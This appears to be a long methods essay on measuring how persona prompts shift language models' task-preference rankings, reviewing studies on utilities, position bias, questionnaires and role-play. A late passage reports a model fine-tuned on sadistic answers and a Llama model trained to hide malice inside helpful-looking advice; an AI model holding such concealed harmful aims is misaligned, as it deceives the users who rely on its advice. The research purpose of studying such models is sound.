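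In the later paper, Gilg and colleagues used 6,000 tasks from five public sources: real user requests (WildChat), general instructions (Alpaca), competition mathematics (MATH), requests that tend to provoke refusals (BailBench) and requests that set values against each other (STRESS-TEST). To check whether the scores depended on this mixture, they removed one source at a time from their 4,000 training tasks, along with every comparison involving its tasks, and refitted the scores. The remaining tasks' new scores correlated with their old ones at 0.931 to 0.990.

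Those figures suggest that the kind of task removed mattered little. The correlation was 0.990 without BailBench (about 400 tasks) and 0.974 without STRESS-TEST (about 600). The other three sources contributed about 1,000 tasks each, and removing any one of them gave a correlation between 0.931 and 0.945. The correlation fell as more comparisons were removed, as it would if the remaining scores had only become noisier.

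A correlation over the whole pool can also overstate how repeatable the ranking is. Gemma avoids harmful requests so strongly that two runs would both rank them below the harmless ones, even if they ordered the poems quite differently. Claims about particular tasks therefore also need a repeatability figure for each topic. The top and bottom of a ranking need extra care because badly measured tasks tend to land there by chance. When Gilg and colleagues listed each persona's favourite and least favourite tasks, they used only the half of the tasks with the smallest uncertainty.

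Averaging over a topic reduces the noise but relies on the topic labels. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labeled the full pool of tasks, and its labels matched a Gemini model's on 88.2% of the tasks where both used a label from the shared list. Wrong labels usually make topics look more alike than they are, so they are more likely to hide a character's shift than to create a false one.

### Position bias and refusals

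Models sometimes pick an option because of its position. Mazeika and colleagues found that, on pairs without a clear favourite, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B", whatever the letters stood for. Offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders. In both orders, it chose the money when they raised the sum to $10,000 and the car when they lowered it to $1,000. They conclude that a model forced to choose expresses indifference by always giving the same letter.

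If an experimenter always showed the car first, she would record a strong preference for cars. Averaging over both orders gives 50% instead, and in a wide range of models this made the fitted scores better at predicting held-out pairs. The money example supports the view that the order bias reflects indifference, since the bias vanished once the stakes were clearly unequal. But a model that ignored the options would also average 50%, so the average can't be used to tell whether Ruth was indifferent to the options or wasn't paying attention to them.

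Gilg and colleagues instead drew the order of each pair at random when they measured utilities. This takes fewer queries and removes the bias on average, but leaves some noise in individual pairs. Showing both orders also lets the experimenter measure how often the model picks the same letter after the options swap places. She should report this rate separately for Ruth and the Assistant, because a long biography before the question might make the model pick one letter more often regardless of the options. That would shrink the gaps between Ruth's scores and make her preferences look weaker than they are.

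Refusals are harder to correct. In the earlier report, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, refused in about 35% of cases involving harmful requests, 34% involving security and legal topics and 26% involving the manipulation of AI models. The report suggests that these refusals made the fitted scores less reliable, but the evidence is indirect. A predictor of the scores did better on safety topics when it was trained without them, as would be expected if the scores for those topics were mostly adding noise.

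How refusals are counted can change a score considerably. Suppose a model is offered a choice between a harmful request and an essay 20 times. It picks the essay 12 times and the harmful request once, and refuses to choose the other 7 times. Leaving out the refusals gives the harmful request a win rate of 1 in 13, or 8%, which puts its score 1.4 below the essay's. Counting each refusal as a loss for the harmful request gives 5% and a gap of 1.6. Counting each as a tie gives 22.5% and a gap of about 0.8. None of these methods is correct in general, because a refusal may reflect dislike of the task or a trained rule that has little to do with the character. The safest course is to record refusals as a third kind of answer, report them by topic and persona, and refit the scores without the topics where refusals are common.

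A model can also refuse to play the character. When Gilg and colleagues gave Gemma their evil persona and asked what makes a meaningful life, it declined the role and answered as a harmless AI assistant, talking about empathy and growth. If it declined the role but still chose between tasks, the experimenter would record the Assistant's preference as the character's. The experimenter can't detect this from single-letter answers, so it is worth collecting some longer replies.

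### Putting two characters on the same scale

Utility scores fitted to choices have an arbitrary zero point and scale. Adding 10 to every score doesn't change the gaps between them, so the choice probabilities stay the same. They also stay the same if every μ and σ is doubled. So if the Assistant's scores for the contract, the proof and the poem are 2, 1 and 0 and Ruth's are 14, 12 and 10, that doesn't mean Ruth likes everything more than the Assistant does. The two would have the same choice probabilities if each of Ruth's σs were twice the Assistant's.

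Gilg and colleagues therefore standardised the scores within each persona before comparing topics. This means subtracting the persona's mean score and dividing by its standard deviation:

z(o) = (μ(o) − mean) / standard deviation

In the example, both characters then have 1.22, 0 and −1.22. A persona's topic profile consists of its standardised scores averaged over each topic.

Standardising removes information about how strong a character's preferences are. A character who chooses almost at random will have the same spread of standardised scores as one with strong preferences, and dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies noise. If Dale doesn't care what he does as long as it's short, that indifference is part of his character, but it would show only in his raw win rates on the common set of pairs, not in his standardised profile. Standardised scores also depend on the pool of tasks,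 because zero means average for that pool. If a fifth of the pool is harmful requests that the Assistant loathes, it will seem to like every ordinary topic.

### Longer answers

Most chatbot users never ask for a choice between A and B, so it matters whether the same preferences appear in longer replies. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, compared short choices with longer replies in five families of small models. For the short format, models chose between two actions in each of 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether someone should disclose her state of health. Each action came with a set of values, such as honesty or privacy, and an algorithm designed for rating players in team games estimated how much weight the model gave each of 301 values. For the long format, models wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments about a dilemma, with instructions to put the values they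 cared about most first. GPT-4o identified the values in each argument, and values that tended to appear earlier ranked higher.

The two sets of value preferences correlated only weakly, though post-training improved the agreement somewhat. The formats differ in more than length, because one measure comes from decisions and the other from the order of arguments. A person might well make a decision to protect privacy and still open an essay with an argument about honesty. Comparing the long formats with each other avoids this problem because they share the same measure, but their agreement was also mostly weak. Answers with 10 and 20 arguments resembled each other more than either resembled answers with 5.

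Mazeika and colleagues made a more direct comparison. They asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire, and checked whether the answer was the option with the highest fitted utility. For the largest models, it was more than 60% of the time. That is far above chance with many paintings to choose from, but the ranking still doesn't predict a large minority of answers. So Ruth's one-letter choices are some guide to her longer replies, but can't replace them. An experimenter can check part of this with little extra work by letting the model start its chosen task in a sample of pairs, instead of answering with a letter, and comparing the win rates from the two methods.

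### Whether there is a ranking at all

A fitting program will return a score for every option even if the model picks at random, so the experimenter needs evidence that the scores reflect actual preferences. One check is to look for cycles, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. If every preference were a coin flip, a quarter of triples would form cycles. Mazeika and colleagues sampled triples at random and found that fewer than 1% formed cycles for the largest models.

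This rules out random picking, but it is a fairly easy test. A random triple from their list might contain a kayak, a cure for a disease and an asteroid impact, and hardly anybody would have circular preferences among those. Triples of options with similar scores would be a harder test, and they matter more for Ruth because a subtle character will mostly change the order of options that were already close.

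The experimenter can also check the scores by fitting them on some pairs and using them to predict the picks on others. Mazeika and colleagues found that such predictions grew more accurate as models became larger. In the earlier report from Gilg's project, the fitted scores could account for only about 87% of Gemma's choices, but some misses are to be expected. If a model picks the contract over the proof 60% of the time, even accurate scores will mispredict about 40% of its individual picks between the two. A fair test therefore compares the accuracy achieved with the accuracy that the fitted probabilities imply, rather than with 100%.

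Researchers can use gambles to test whether the distances between scores are meaningful. If receiving $100 has one score and receiving nothing has another, an even chance of either should score about halfway between them. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' scores fit this pattern more closely.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that this is too easy because, as philosophers have long pointed out, one can fit a utility function to almost any fixed set of choices. They argue that if a model really prefers A to B because of some feature of A, it should also prefer an improved A with more of that feature. They took statements from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three weaker and three stronger versions of each, making a seven-step ladder. After human review and checks by another model, 100 ladders remained. They then compared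 each step with the same 30 statements from outside the ladder, 20 times per pair with the order balanced. The rate at which a model chooses a step over any given outside statement should never fall as the steps get stronger.

Averaged over 16 model configurations, it behaved this way in only 59.5% of cases. Results ranged from 10.1% for the base version of GLM-4.5 to 80.1% for Opus 4.6 with reasoning on. The models did understand the ladders, since they picked the higher step 97.3% of the time when comparing two steps of the same ladder directly. The step also helped predict choices on held-out pairs, so a good fit on new pairs can coexist with frequent reversals.

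The finding is a reason for caution, but the headline figure exaggerates the disorder because one small dip anywhere on the ladder counts as a failure. A model that got each of the six steps right 92% of the time, independently, would score about 60%. A model that is insensitive to the steps can also score well, because a win rate that stays at 100% throughout passes. Opus 4.6, which had the best score, had notably flat curves. GLM-4.5's base version had the worst score, although its win rates followed a rising trend about as closely as any model's. Ajayi and colleagues read its preferences from the probabilities it assigned to the answers, which probably left few exact ties and so made tiny dips count.

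Their stronger evidence is that the failures cluster by subject, whereas noise would presumably spread them more evenly. Without reasoning, win rates rose properly in 68% of cases for statements about life and species, but in only 38% for personal freedom and 40% for religion. A character's ranking could also be orderly on some topics and not on others, so a single coherence score for Ruth would not be enough.

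The ladder test has to be adapted for tasks. Ajayi and colleagues excluded jobs and work activities because having more of one is not clearly better or worse. For Ruth, the order of the steps has to come from her prediction key. The lowest step might be checking a contract with a misspelt name, the middle one checking a contract with two conflicting dates, and the highest checking one whose contradictions decide who pays for a lost ship. If independent raters agree that the higher steps should appeal more to someone who wants accounts to hold up, Ruth should choose the contract over the same poem more often at each higher step. The Assistant needs to be tested on the same ladder, since it may also prefer the third contract.

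### Why questionnaires are weaker

Giving Ruth a personality questionnaire would take much less work. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, tested how stable the answers to such questionnaires are. They gave 25 open models two standard questionnaires, one for the "Big Five" traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and one for manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy. The models rated each statement from 1 to 5. The researchers kept the wording fixed, set the temperature to 0 and shuffled the questions into 250 different orders.

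Reordering alone could shift the scores substantially. Larger models were steadier, but even for those with more than 400 billion parameters, the scores had standard deviations above 0.3 points on the five-point scale. Rewriting the statements to suit a language model, for example by replacing one about feeling depressed with one about focusing on negative aspects, did not make the answers steadier.

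Part of the instability comes from how people usually give questionnaires. The models answered the statements one after another in a single conversation, so reordering the statements changed which answers came before each one. Starting a fresh conversation for each statement would remove that influence, and paired choices need the same precaution. Choices are also sensitive to wording and position, as the flight questions and the letter bias show, so stability alone isn't enough reason to prefer them to questionnaires.

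The main advantage of choices is that they can reveal when a character has no consistent ranking, which separate ratings can't do in a comparable way. Ruth can rate proofs, contracts and poems all at 4 without contradicting herself, and the experimenter learns little. When she has to choose between them, she must give something up, and her choices can form a cycle, such as proofs over contracts, contracts over poems and poems over proofs. She can also fail to choose an option as often as a ranking predicts, such as 93% of the time.

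Tosato and colleagues found that personas changed the scores. Compared with the Assistant, an antisocial persona scored lower on the positive traits and higher on the negative ones, and a Buddhist monk gave steadier answers. But they based the antisocial persona on psychiatric diagnostic criteria, which overlap heavily with statements about callousness and manipulation. For this test, the persona therefore describes the traits explicitly, so its scores are poor evidence that a model can infer traits from an account of someone's life.

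Reasoning before answering generally made questionnaire answers more variable, apparently because the models reached different justifications on different runs. In the ladder experiment, it made choices more orderly in five of the six models that Ajayi and colleagues tested with and without it. The smallest version of GPT-5.4 rose from 25.3% to 58.2%, though GLM-4.5's chat version fell from 79.5% to 70.7%. Both results can be right, because the first study measured whether an answer repeats and the second measured whether a set of answers fits together. If Ruth is allowed to reason before choosing, the Assistant should be too, or the difference between their rankings may come from the reasoning.

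## Measuring how far the character changes the ranking

The simplest way to compare the Assistant's utility scores with Ruth Dorsey's for the same tasks is to compute their correlation. The correlation is 1 if Ruth's scores rise and fall exactly with the Assistant's, 0 if the Assistant's score for a task doesn't help predict Ruth's, and negative if Ruth tends to like what the Assistant avoids. The scores have an arbitrary zero point and scale, but neither affects the correlation.

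Pearson's correlation uses the scores themselves, so it gives more weight to extreme tasks, such as harmful requests that the Assistant dislikes far more than anything else. Spearman's uses only each task's place in the ranking. If the two correlations differ a lot, a few extreme tasks are probably strongly affecting Pearson's.

### Correcting for noise

Even two runs of the Assistant don't correlate perfectly, so a correlation below 1 isn't enough to show that a character changes the ranking. Each measured score is a true score plus random error. The reliability of a run is the share of the variation in its measured scores that comes from variation in the true scores. The experimenter estimates it by measuring the same character twice and correlating the two sets of scores.

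Errors in Ruth's run have nothing to do with errors in the Assistant's. They widen the spread of both lists without making them rise and fall together, which pulls the measured correlation towards zero. A standard correction reverses this:

r(corrected) = r(measured) / √(reliability of Assistant's run × reliability of Ruth's run)

Suppose the measured correlation is 0.45 (the numbers here are invented). If both runs have a reliability of 0.94, the square root is 0.94 and the corrected correlation is 0.48. If Ruth's run has a reliability of only 0.60, the square root falls to 0.75 and the corrected correlation rises to 0.60. In that second case, an experimenter who measured the Assistant twice and Ruth once, and assumed both runs were equally reliable, would exaggerate how different Ruth is from the Assistant. Ruth's run could easily be the noisier one, since three sentences leave much about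 her undetermined.

The reliabilities also have to come from the same tasks and the same number of comparisons as the correlation. Otherwise, dividing by them can give a value above 1, which is impossible for a true correlation. In the Gemma-3-27B results mentioned earlier, the correlation between the empty prompt and "You are a helpful assistant" was 0.975 on 200 tasks, but the repeatability figure of 0.94 came from a different set of 10,000 tasks. Dividing the first by the second gives 1.04.

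When a reliability is very low, the correction magnifies small errors in the measured correlation, so it is better to collect more comparisons. The experimenter also has to decide what counts as a repeat. If the second run uses a reworded description of Ruth, the corrected correlation shows whether her ranking differs from the Assistant's by more than rewording her description changes it.

### What one correlation can hide

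A subtle character can change several preferences and barely affect the correlation. Say Ruth moves one task in ten by a standard deviation, half of them up and half down, and leaves the rest alone. If those tasks are spread evenly over the Assistant's ranking, the true correlation is still about 0.95. Most implied preferences probably have a similarly small effect on the correlation, so a high correlation is weak evidence that Ruth has none.

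One can also make the opposite mistake and overestimate how much of the ranking a character changes. Suppose one-tenth of the tasks in a pool are harmful requests. On average, the Assistant puts them three standard deviations below the harmless tasks, and a villain puts them three above. The two agree perfectly on the order within each group, but their correlation over the whole pool is only about 0.1. If the distance were four standard deviations, the correlation would be −0.18. Someone who saw only that negative correlation might conclude that the villain had reversed the whole ranking, although the order of the harmless tasks, which make up nine-tenths of the pool, is unchanged.

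Recomputing the correlation without the harmful requests would show this, and comparing the characters topic by topic would show more. The neutral characters also provide a baseline. If the florist and the other four correlate with the Assistant at between 0.90 and 0.95 after correction, and Ruth at 0.92, her description has changed the ranking no more than a neutral one would.

### Large changes on Gemma-3-27B

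The clearest reorderings come from the explicit personas of Gilg and colleagues. They measured their final six personas and the Assistant on the full 6,000 tasks and fitted a separate set of scores for each. The six personas' rankings had correlations with the Assistant's ranging from −0.146, for the evil persona, to about 0.45. Among all seven rankings, the highest correlation between any two was 0.51, between the mathematician and the strategist, and the lowest was −0.27, between the slacker and the evil persona.

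Noise is unlikely to explain these results. If the Assistant's run had a reliability of 0.94, a character with the same true preferences would need a reliability of about 0.2 to produce a measured correlation of 0.45. Noise pulls correlations towards zero, so it can't explain the negative ones. With 6,000 tasks, a correlation of −0.146 is very unlikely to occur by chance.

The highest correlation is only 0.51 partly because the researchers treated characters that correlated above 0.75 as redundant when choosing the final set. Aura correlated at 0.79 with a poet among the candidates, so they kept only Aura.

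Gilg and colleagues also list the three tasks that each character liked most and least. Here are the lists for two characters and the Assistant, in paraphrase:

| Character | Most preferred | Least preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | a storytelling introduction; a creative analogy; a comic story set in the TV show "Outlander" | bribing employees to leak information; false anti-ageing claims for herbal supplements; deepfake videos of satisfied customers |
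| Mathematician | a collision between two steel balls; a coding task about coprime integers; a question on spherical coordinates | a dialogue about global warming; a story about a dog and a cat who become friends; a scene for a romantic comedy |
| Slacker | replying to a remark (two such tasks); saying whether it is true that sharks are mammals | hijacking accounts after a data breach; abusing the law on sealing criminal records; a ballot-harvesting scam |

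The mathematician's list fits his description at both ends. He dislikes creative writing so much that it replaces harmful requests at the bottom. The slacker's favourites also fit his description, but his bottom three are harmful requests, like the Assistant's, rather than the long proofs and hard coding that his description names. Gilg and colleagues consider every character's top and bottom tasks a match for its prompt. A simpler explanation for the slacker's bottom three is that the model kept the Assistant's aversions when it changed character, although the slacker might also avoid planning a scam because it takes a lot of work.

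The evil persona reverses the Assistant's preferences about harm, but it also dislikes some harmless tasks. Its three least preferred tasks, in a row the paper labels "Sadist", include naming three types of renewable energy. The slacker likes quick factual questions like this one, which may help explain why these two characters disagree most.

Even a short statement of taste can change the ranking a lot. In the earlier report from the same project, prompts like "You adore cheese" gave scores that barely correlated with the default ones (0.11). This figure probably depends on how many of the tasks concerned the subjects in the prompts, since such a low correlation would be surprising in a general pool of thousands of tasks, where hardly any mention cheese. With mixed tasks, such as mathematics problems about cheese, the new scores stayed closer to the default, apparently because the model's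 preference for mathematics remained.

Because all these prompts state preferences, the results leave open how far an implicit description would move Gemma's ranking.

### Studies that find little movement

Other researchers describe a character by demographics alone and find that the model's values hardly change. Lee, Lee and Cho (2024), in *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models*, gave seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, 200 personas with randomly drawn age, sex, income, religion, job and country. The models answered two psychological questionnaires on six-point scales, one about moral concerns and one about personal values. On average, about 60% of answers fell on a single option. When the researchers ranked the values by average score, the order under the personas correlated at 0.90 to 0.98 with the order without a persona.

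They call this resistance inertia and measure it for each moral concern as

I = 1 − H / log₂ 6

where H is the entropy of the answers across personas, a measure of how spread out they are. I is 0 if all six options are equally common and 1 if every persona gives the same answer. It was 0.46 for avoiding harm and 0.50 for fairness, where around 90% of answers fell on two neighbouring options. For loyalty to one's group, authority and purity, it was between 0.17 and 0.20.

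Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with three separate sets of 200 personas and found that the average answers correlated at about 0.99. They take this as a sign that the bias lies in the model. But the averages of three large random samples of real people would agree about as well, however much the individuals differed, because the differences average out. The average order of the values can hide differences in the same way, since a devout persona may move tradition up and a secular one may move it down. The rankings are also so short that, with the five moral concerns, swapping one adjacent pair lowers Spearman's correlation from 1 to 0.90.

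The concentration of individual answers is harder to dismiss, because opposite shifts can't cancel out in individual answers. But it isn't clear how much the answers should vary. More than 90% of the answers from Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o expressed strong agreement that hurting a defenceless animal is among the worst things a person can do, and most people of any income or religion would presumably agree too. Without answers from matching human respondents, we can't tell how much of the uniformity is a failure.

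Random sampling also produced some improbable people. One sample persona is a Black Muslim man born in Macao and living in Italy, who owns or manages a farm, has the highest possible income, and has no schooling beyond early childhood. These attributes give the model little idea of what he is like.

Lee and colleagues did find shifts when they separated the personas by attribute. Average scores for tradition ran from 2.48 for personas without a religion to 4.32 for Orthodox ones, an effect of 1.42 standard deviations. Religion had a much smaller effect (0.32) on universalism, a concern for all people and for nature, and sex had almost no effect on any of the values (at most 0.17). The model therefore responds to a demographic detail that bears on the question, though the researchers note that it may be repeating a stereotype about Orthodox believers.

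Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, tested whether personas express their values in conversation. They based about 1,200 personas on real respondents to the World Values Survey, a large international study of beliefs. Each persona had a position on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with survival to concern with self-expression. Pairs of personas discussed subjects such as water limits for farmers, and another model judged which values each speaker had expressed.

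Over the first two conversations, 44.2% of personas clearly expressed their assigned values with GPT-4o, 44.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 32.1% with the small open model Gemma-4-E4B. By the same strict standard, only 1.9% to 6.4% drifted over their full series of conversations, so most of the failures were present from the start.

The prompts supplied the values, so the model didn't fail to infer them. Either it read the assigned value in the profile but didn't express it when discussing farm water, or the judge couldn't detect it. Even a faithful persona might say little about tradition in such a discussion, and Atif and colleagues treat their percentages as approximate. They also gave some personas a persuasive style of speaking, which multiplied the odds of failure by 3.3 to 5.0. Asking for a speaking style can apparently interfere with the values a persona expresses.

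Without the demographic details, the success rate rose to 71% for GPT-4o, 68.3% for Gemini and 39% for Gemma. Atif and colleagues conclude that demographic details can interfere with stated values. This is plausible, since a model given "farm worker, 60" might fall back on a stereotype. But they tested only 82 personas this way, chosen to cover all combinations of values evenly. The full set had more personas with middling positions on both scales, which were hard for the models to maintain. Part of the improvement may therefore come from an easier mix of personas. Running the same 82 with their demographics restored would show how much came from removing the details.

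*Stable Behavior, Limited Variation* (da Silva, Minetto and colleagues, 2026) extends the question to images. Personas that varied in gender, economic status, politics and personality judged pictures of city scenes, and their behavior was stable, with limited variation.

*Two-Faced Social Agents* (Suresh, 2025) found that role had little effect on mathematics answers, but its finding on preferences is closer to a positive result than a null one. Suresh gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash fifteen roles of low, middle or high socioeconomic status, then tested them on 28 mathematics questions from an American college admission test and 16 questions about preferences. GPT-5 and Gemini answered all the mathematics questions correctly in every role. Claude made a few mistakes, more of them when playing richer people, which reverses the pattern among real students. Suresh describes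 the similarity of the mathematics results across roles as a collapse of the role.

But solving problems tests ability rather than preference. Ruth could be bad at proofs and still choose them. On the preference questions, all three models' answers varied with the role, with an average effect that Suresh calculates as 0.52 to 0.58. He uses different statistics from Lee and colleagues, so the effect sizes aren't comparable. Answers about attitudes to risk, spending a windfall and buying a car differed clearly between the groups. Answers to eight other questions, including those on emergency savings and renting or buying a home, didn't differ significantly in any model.

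Some of those eight probably showed no difference because the experiment was small, with fifteen roles split into three groups of four to six. When Suresh repeated the test on Claude with 45 roles, differences appeared for student loans, moving to another region and emergency savings, but still not for renting or buying or for flexible work. An experimenter who finds no effect should check how small an effect the design could have detected before attributing the result to the model.

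### Why the studies disagree

Gilg's prompts include explicit preferences, while demographic prompts leave the model to infer them. This difference could explain the contrast between the mathematician and Lee's random personas, but it doesn't explain all the results. The personas in the conversation study often failed to show their stated values, whereas Suresh's roles changed the answers about cars and risk.

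How directly the description bears on the choice may be a better predictor of how far the ranking changes. Religion is relevant to how much someone values tradition, and income to what car they buy. "You adore cheese" bears on cheese tasks so directly that the model doesn't have to infer anything. But you can infer almost nothing about how much somebody cares about fairness from knowing that he is a divorced sales clerk with an income of 6 out of 10. If this is right, the demographic results suggest that Ruth's age and job alone would change the ranking little. Her full description could still change it, because her habits were chosen to be relevant to the tasks.

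Subject matter could also explain the difference. Gilg's pool consists mostly of ordinary tasks, on which a character can differ from the Assistant without objection, whereas the questionnaires ask about right and wrong. In Lee's results, harm and fairness moved least, and the slacker kept the Assistant's aversion to harmful requests even as his other preferences changed. But the evil persona's ranking did go against the Assistant's, so a sufficiently explicit prompt can overcome resistance to changing moral preferences in at least one model.

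The contrast looks sharper because the two studies summarise their answers differently. Gilg's correlations compare one character at a time with the Assistant, while most of Lee's figures pool hundreds of characters. Averaging the scores of the mathematician, the slacker and the other four might produce a result that correlates with the Assistant's scores better than most of the six do individually.

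The studies differ in all these ways at once, and also in their models, so comparing them can't separate the causes. An experiment could do so with three versions of Dale Pruitt: the explicit slacker prompt, the account of his life at the motel, and a bare list of his age, sex, job and income. Each version would choose between ordinary tasks and answer moral questions, with its own repeat run for the noise correction. If the prompt has to state preferences to have a large effect, only the slacker prompt should move choices far from the Assistant's. If relevant details are enough, the motel account should also change the task choices, but the bare list should not. If moral answers are harder to shift, even the slacker prompt should change answers about fairness less than it changes task choices. Testing this last prediction requires moral questions that a lazy person might answer differently,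 such as whether it is wrong to let a colleague do your share.

### Failing to infer and failing to adopt

Suppose Ruth's corrected correlation with the Assistant is 0.98, no lower than that of the neutral characters, and a cheese prompt confirms that the measurement works. The model may not have inferred what Ruth would like, or it may have inferred it and still chosen as the Assistant. To tell these apart, the experimenter can give the model the same description in the third person and ask which of two tasks Ruth Dorsey would choose.

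The comparison is informative only for pairs on which the prediction key and the Assistant disagree. For those pairs, there are four main outcomes:

| Asked about Ruth, the model predicts | Speaking as Ruth, the model chooses | Likely diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| the key's answer | the key's answer | it inferred her preference and adopted it |
| the key's answer | the Assistant's answer | it inferred her preference but didn't adopt it |
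| the Assistant's answer | the Assistant's answer | it didn't infer her preference, or the description doesn't imply one |
| the Assistant's answer | the key's answer | the role brought out something the question did not |

In the third case, if the human raters who wrote the key agreed about Ruth's preference from the description alone, the description contained the information and the model missed it.

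Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, ran a comparison of this kind with countries in place of characters. They put 101 questions from the World Values Survey to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, across thirteen combinations of country and language. In one version, the model answered as if it came from a particular country, such as Kenya. In another, it predicted how someone from that country would answer. In a third, the user mentioned coming from that country, and a fourth included no country.

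The researchers measured each answer's distance from the real answers in that country, on a scale from 0 to 1, and how much closer it was than the model's default answer in English. GPT-5.4's default answers were 0.34 away on average. Playing a person from the country reduced the distance by 0.031, and predicting that person's answer reduced it by 0.073. Prediction came closer than role-play in all thirteen cases for GPT-5.4 and for Gemini, and in eleven for Qwen. For Claude, both methods reduced the distance by 0.019, and prediction came closer in seven cases.

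GPT-5.4 therefore appears to contain more information about Kenyans than it uses when it answers as one. Mentioning the user's country helped even less (0.007), which is unsurprising because that prompt doesn't instruct the model to adopt anyone's views.

However, the scoring may favour prediction over role-play. The 21,008 answers amount to one for each combination of model, prompt, question and country. If 62% of a country says yes to a yes-or-no question, a model that always predicts "yes" is 0.38 away from the human answers. A model that plays a randomly chosen citizen, as good role-play arguably should, says "no" 38% of the time and is 0.47 away on average, so it would score worse even if it had adopted the country's values perfectly.

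The results also count against that explanation because, in all four models, the role-played answers stayed closer to the default than the predictions did, whereas playing random citizens would tend to move them further away. Incomplete adoption of the character fits this pattern better. The prompt's wording may have contributed, because every version ended by telling an unsure model to choose the option closest to "your view". A model playing a Kenyan could take that as a request for its own opinion.

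The predictions were most accurate on religion and much less accurate on trust in institutions, where GPT-5.4 greatly overestimated how far trust in India exceeds the world average and failed to predict the unusually high trust in China. A persona could therefore give wrong answers about trust just because the model lacks the correct information. A single result across all topics would hide this, so the third-person test needs separate results for each topic.

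With Ruth, the experimenter can avoid the scoring problem by asking the model how many of 100 people who fit her description would choose the proof. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model picks the proof 60 times in 100 as the Assistant and 64 times as Ruth, and predicts 85 for people like her. The role has then moved the choice by 4 points out of a predicted 25, or about a sixth. Models may be poor at estimating proportions, so the direction of the shift is more trustworthy than the fraction.

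Predictions and choices should come from separate conversations, since a model that has just predicted Ruth's choice may repeat it for consistency. The experimenter should also ask for predictions about the neutral characters. If the model predicts that anyone with a job and a few habits would prefer proofs, its prediction for Ruth isn't based on anything specific to her.

### Villains and safety training

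Villains are where a failure to adopt seems most likely. A model that has read thousands of novels surely knows that a villain lies, but its developers have trained it to be honest and harmless. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, tested eighteen models on 800 fictional characters, with 200 at each of four moral levels. The prompts described the character, often with a list of traits, and set a scene for the model to continue. Another model marked every inconsistency with the character on a scale from 1 to 5, and a formula turned the marks into a score:

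S = 5 − 0.5 × (sum of deductions) − 0.1 × (largest deduction) + 0.15 × (number of turns)

The average score was 3.21 for moral paragons, 3.14 for good characters with flaws, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Most of the drop is between flawed good characters and egoists, when characters become selfish but not yet malicious. In one scene between two scheming rulers, Claude Opus 4.1 replaced the manipulation with a shouting match. Letting models reason first didn't help, and neither did changing the prompt from "you are playing" to "you are".

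Yi and colleagues blame safety training, because negative traits drew larger average deductions (3.41) than positive ones (3.16). But among villains, loyalty drew a larger average deduction (3.74) than cruelty (3.33), though only 23 of the villains were loyal. Even among the paragons, loyalty drew 3.43. If safety training were the whole problem, cruelty should be harder to portray than loyalty. Scheming characters may just be difficult to write, because their words and intentions differ, and a weak writer tends to produce a shouting match instead. The judge was also a language model with its own safety training.

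These scores measure writing, so they can miss a persona that chooses like a villain without sounding like one. Gilg's evil persona had a ranking opposed to the Assistant's, but the model dropped the role when asked about a meaningful life. Someone who read only that answer would have missed the change in the model's choices. Relying on the choices alone would also have been a mistake, because they made the model seem to have taken on the role more fully than it had.

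Training can produce the malicious preferences that villain prompts did not. Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned the model Qwen-3.5-122B on sadistic and harmful answers, after which it picked the harmful task in 78% of pairs and refused only 4% of the time. They also measured a version of the small model Llama-3.1-8B that other researchers had trained to hide malice in helpful-looking advice. Its scores correlated with the original's at −0.14, although no prompt described a villain. Such models can clearly hold a malicious ranking, but this doesn't prove that safety training stopped the villain prompts from producing one, since the extra training also supplied many more examples than a prompt does.

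A more direct test would have a model play the same villains before and after its safety training, and also ask both versions the third-person question. If both versions predict the villains' choices equally well but only the earlier one makes those choices in role, safety training is the likely reason the later one doesn't. The earlier version may choose less consistently, so its scores would need their own reliability estimate.

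The sharp drop at egoists matters for milder characters too. Dale, who points at the closet when a guest needs a towel, is more selfish than the Assistant, though he is not a villain. If playing him barely changes the ranking, the model may have been too helpful to play him, even though none of the tasks on his list is harmful. A third version of Dale could test this. He would save effort for everybody, leaving a stack of towels by the door so that no guest has to ask. If his ranking shifts towards short tasks and the original Dale's does not, the model probably has trouble playing the original's selfishness rather than his laziness.

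## Testing whether the changes agree across topics

Suppose the considerate Dale Pruitt does move towards short tasks. That change fits his character, but a character has tastes on many topics, and the changes on different topics may not fit together. For example, a version of Ruth Dorsey might like checking contracts more than the Assistant does but dislike checking invoices, and love poems but detest brainstorming. Her choices could contain no cycles and be the same on every run, and she could sound like a claims adjuster throughout. Yet it is hard to think of anything a person might care about that would explain all four preferences.

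Cross-topic coherence is the degree to which a character's shifts on different topics follow from the same few values. A character's ranking can be consistent and repeatable without it. For example, a character who always picked the task whose first word came earlier in the alphabet would produce an orderly ranking, and the same one a week later, but the ranking wouldn't reflect any recognisable tastes. A model can also write in Ruth's voice while making choices that don't reflect any particular character.

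Real people are only partly coherent. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) starts from the political scientist Philip Converse's 1964 argument that most citizens form opinions issue by issue, and that mainly the politically engaged hold views that line up. A claims adjuster who writes sonnets is unusual but possible. A test therefore has to detect shifts that have too little or too much in common.

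### From scores to shifts

The test starts from topic profiles, which give a persona's average standardised score on each topic. Gilg and colleagues computed these profiles for their six personas, subtracted the Assistant's profile from each, and found that every persona differed from the Assistant in its own way. For a character with implied preferences, the experimenter then needs to subtract the shift that neutral characters also show and compare what remains with the prediction key.

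This calculation for Ruth uses invented numbers and the same number of tasks for each topic. "Advice" means replying to someone in trouble.

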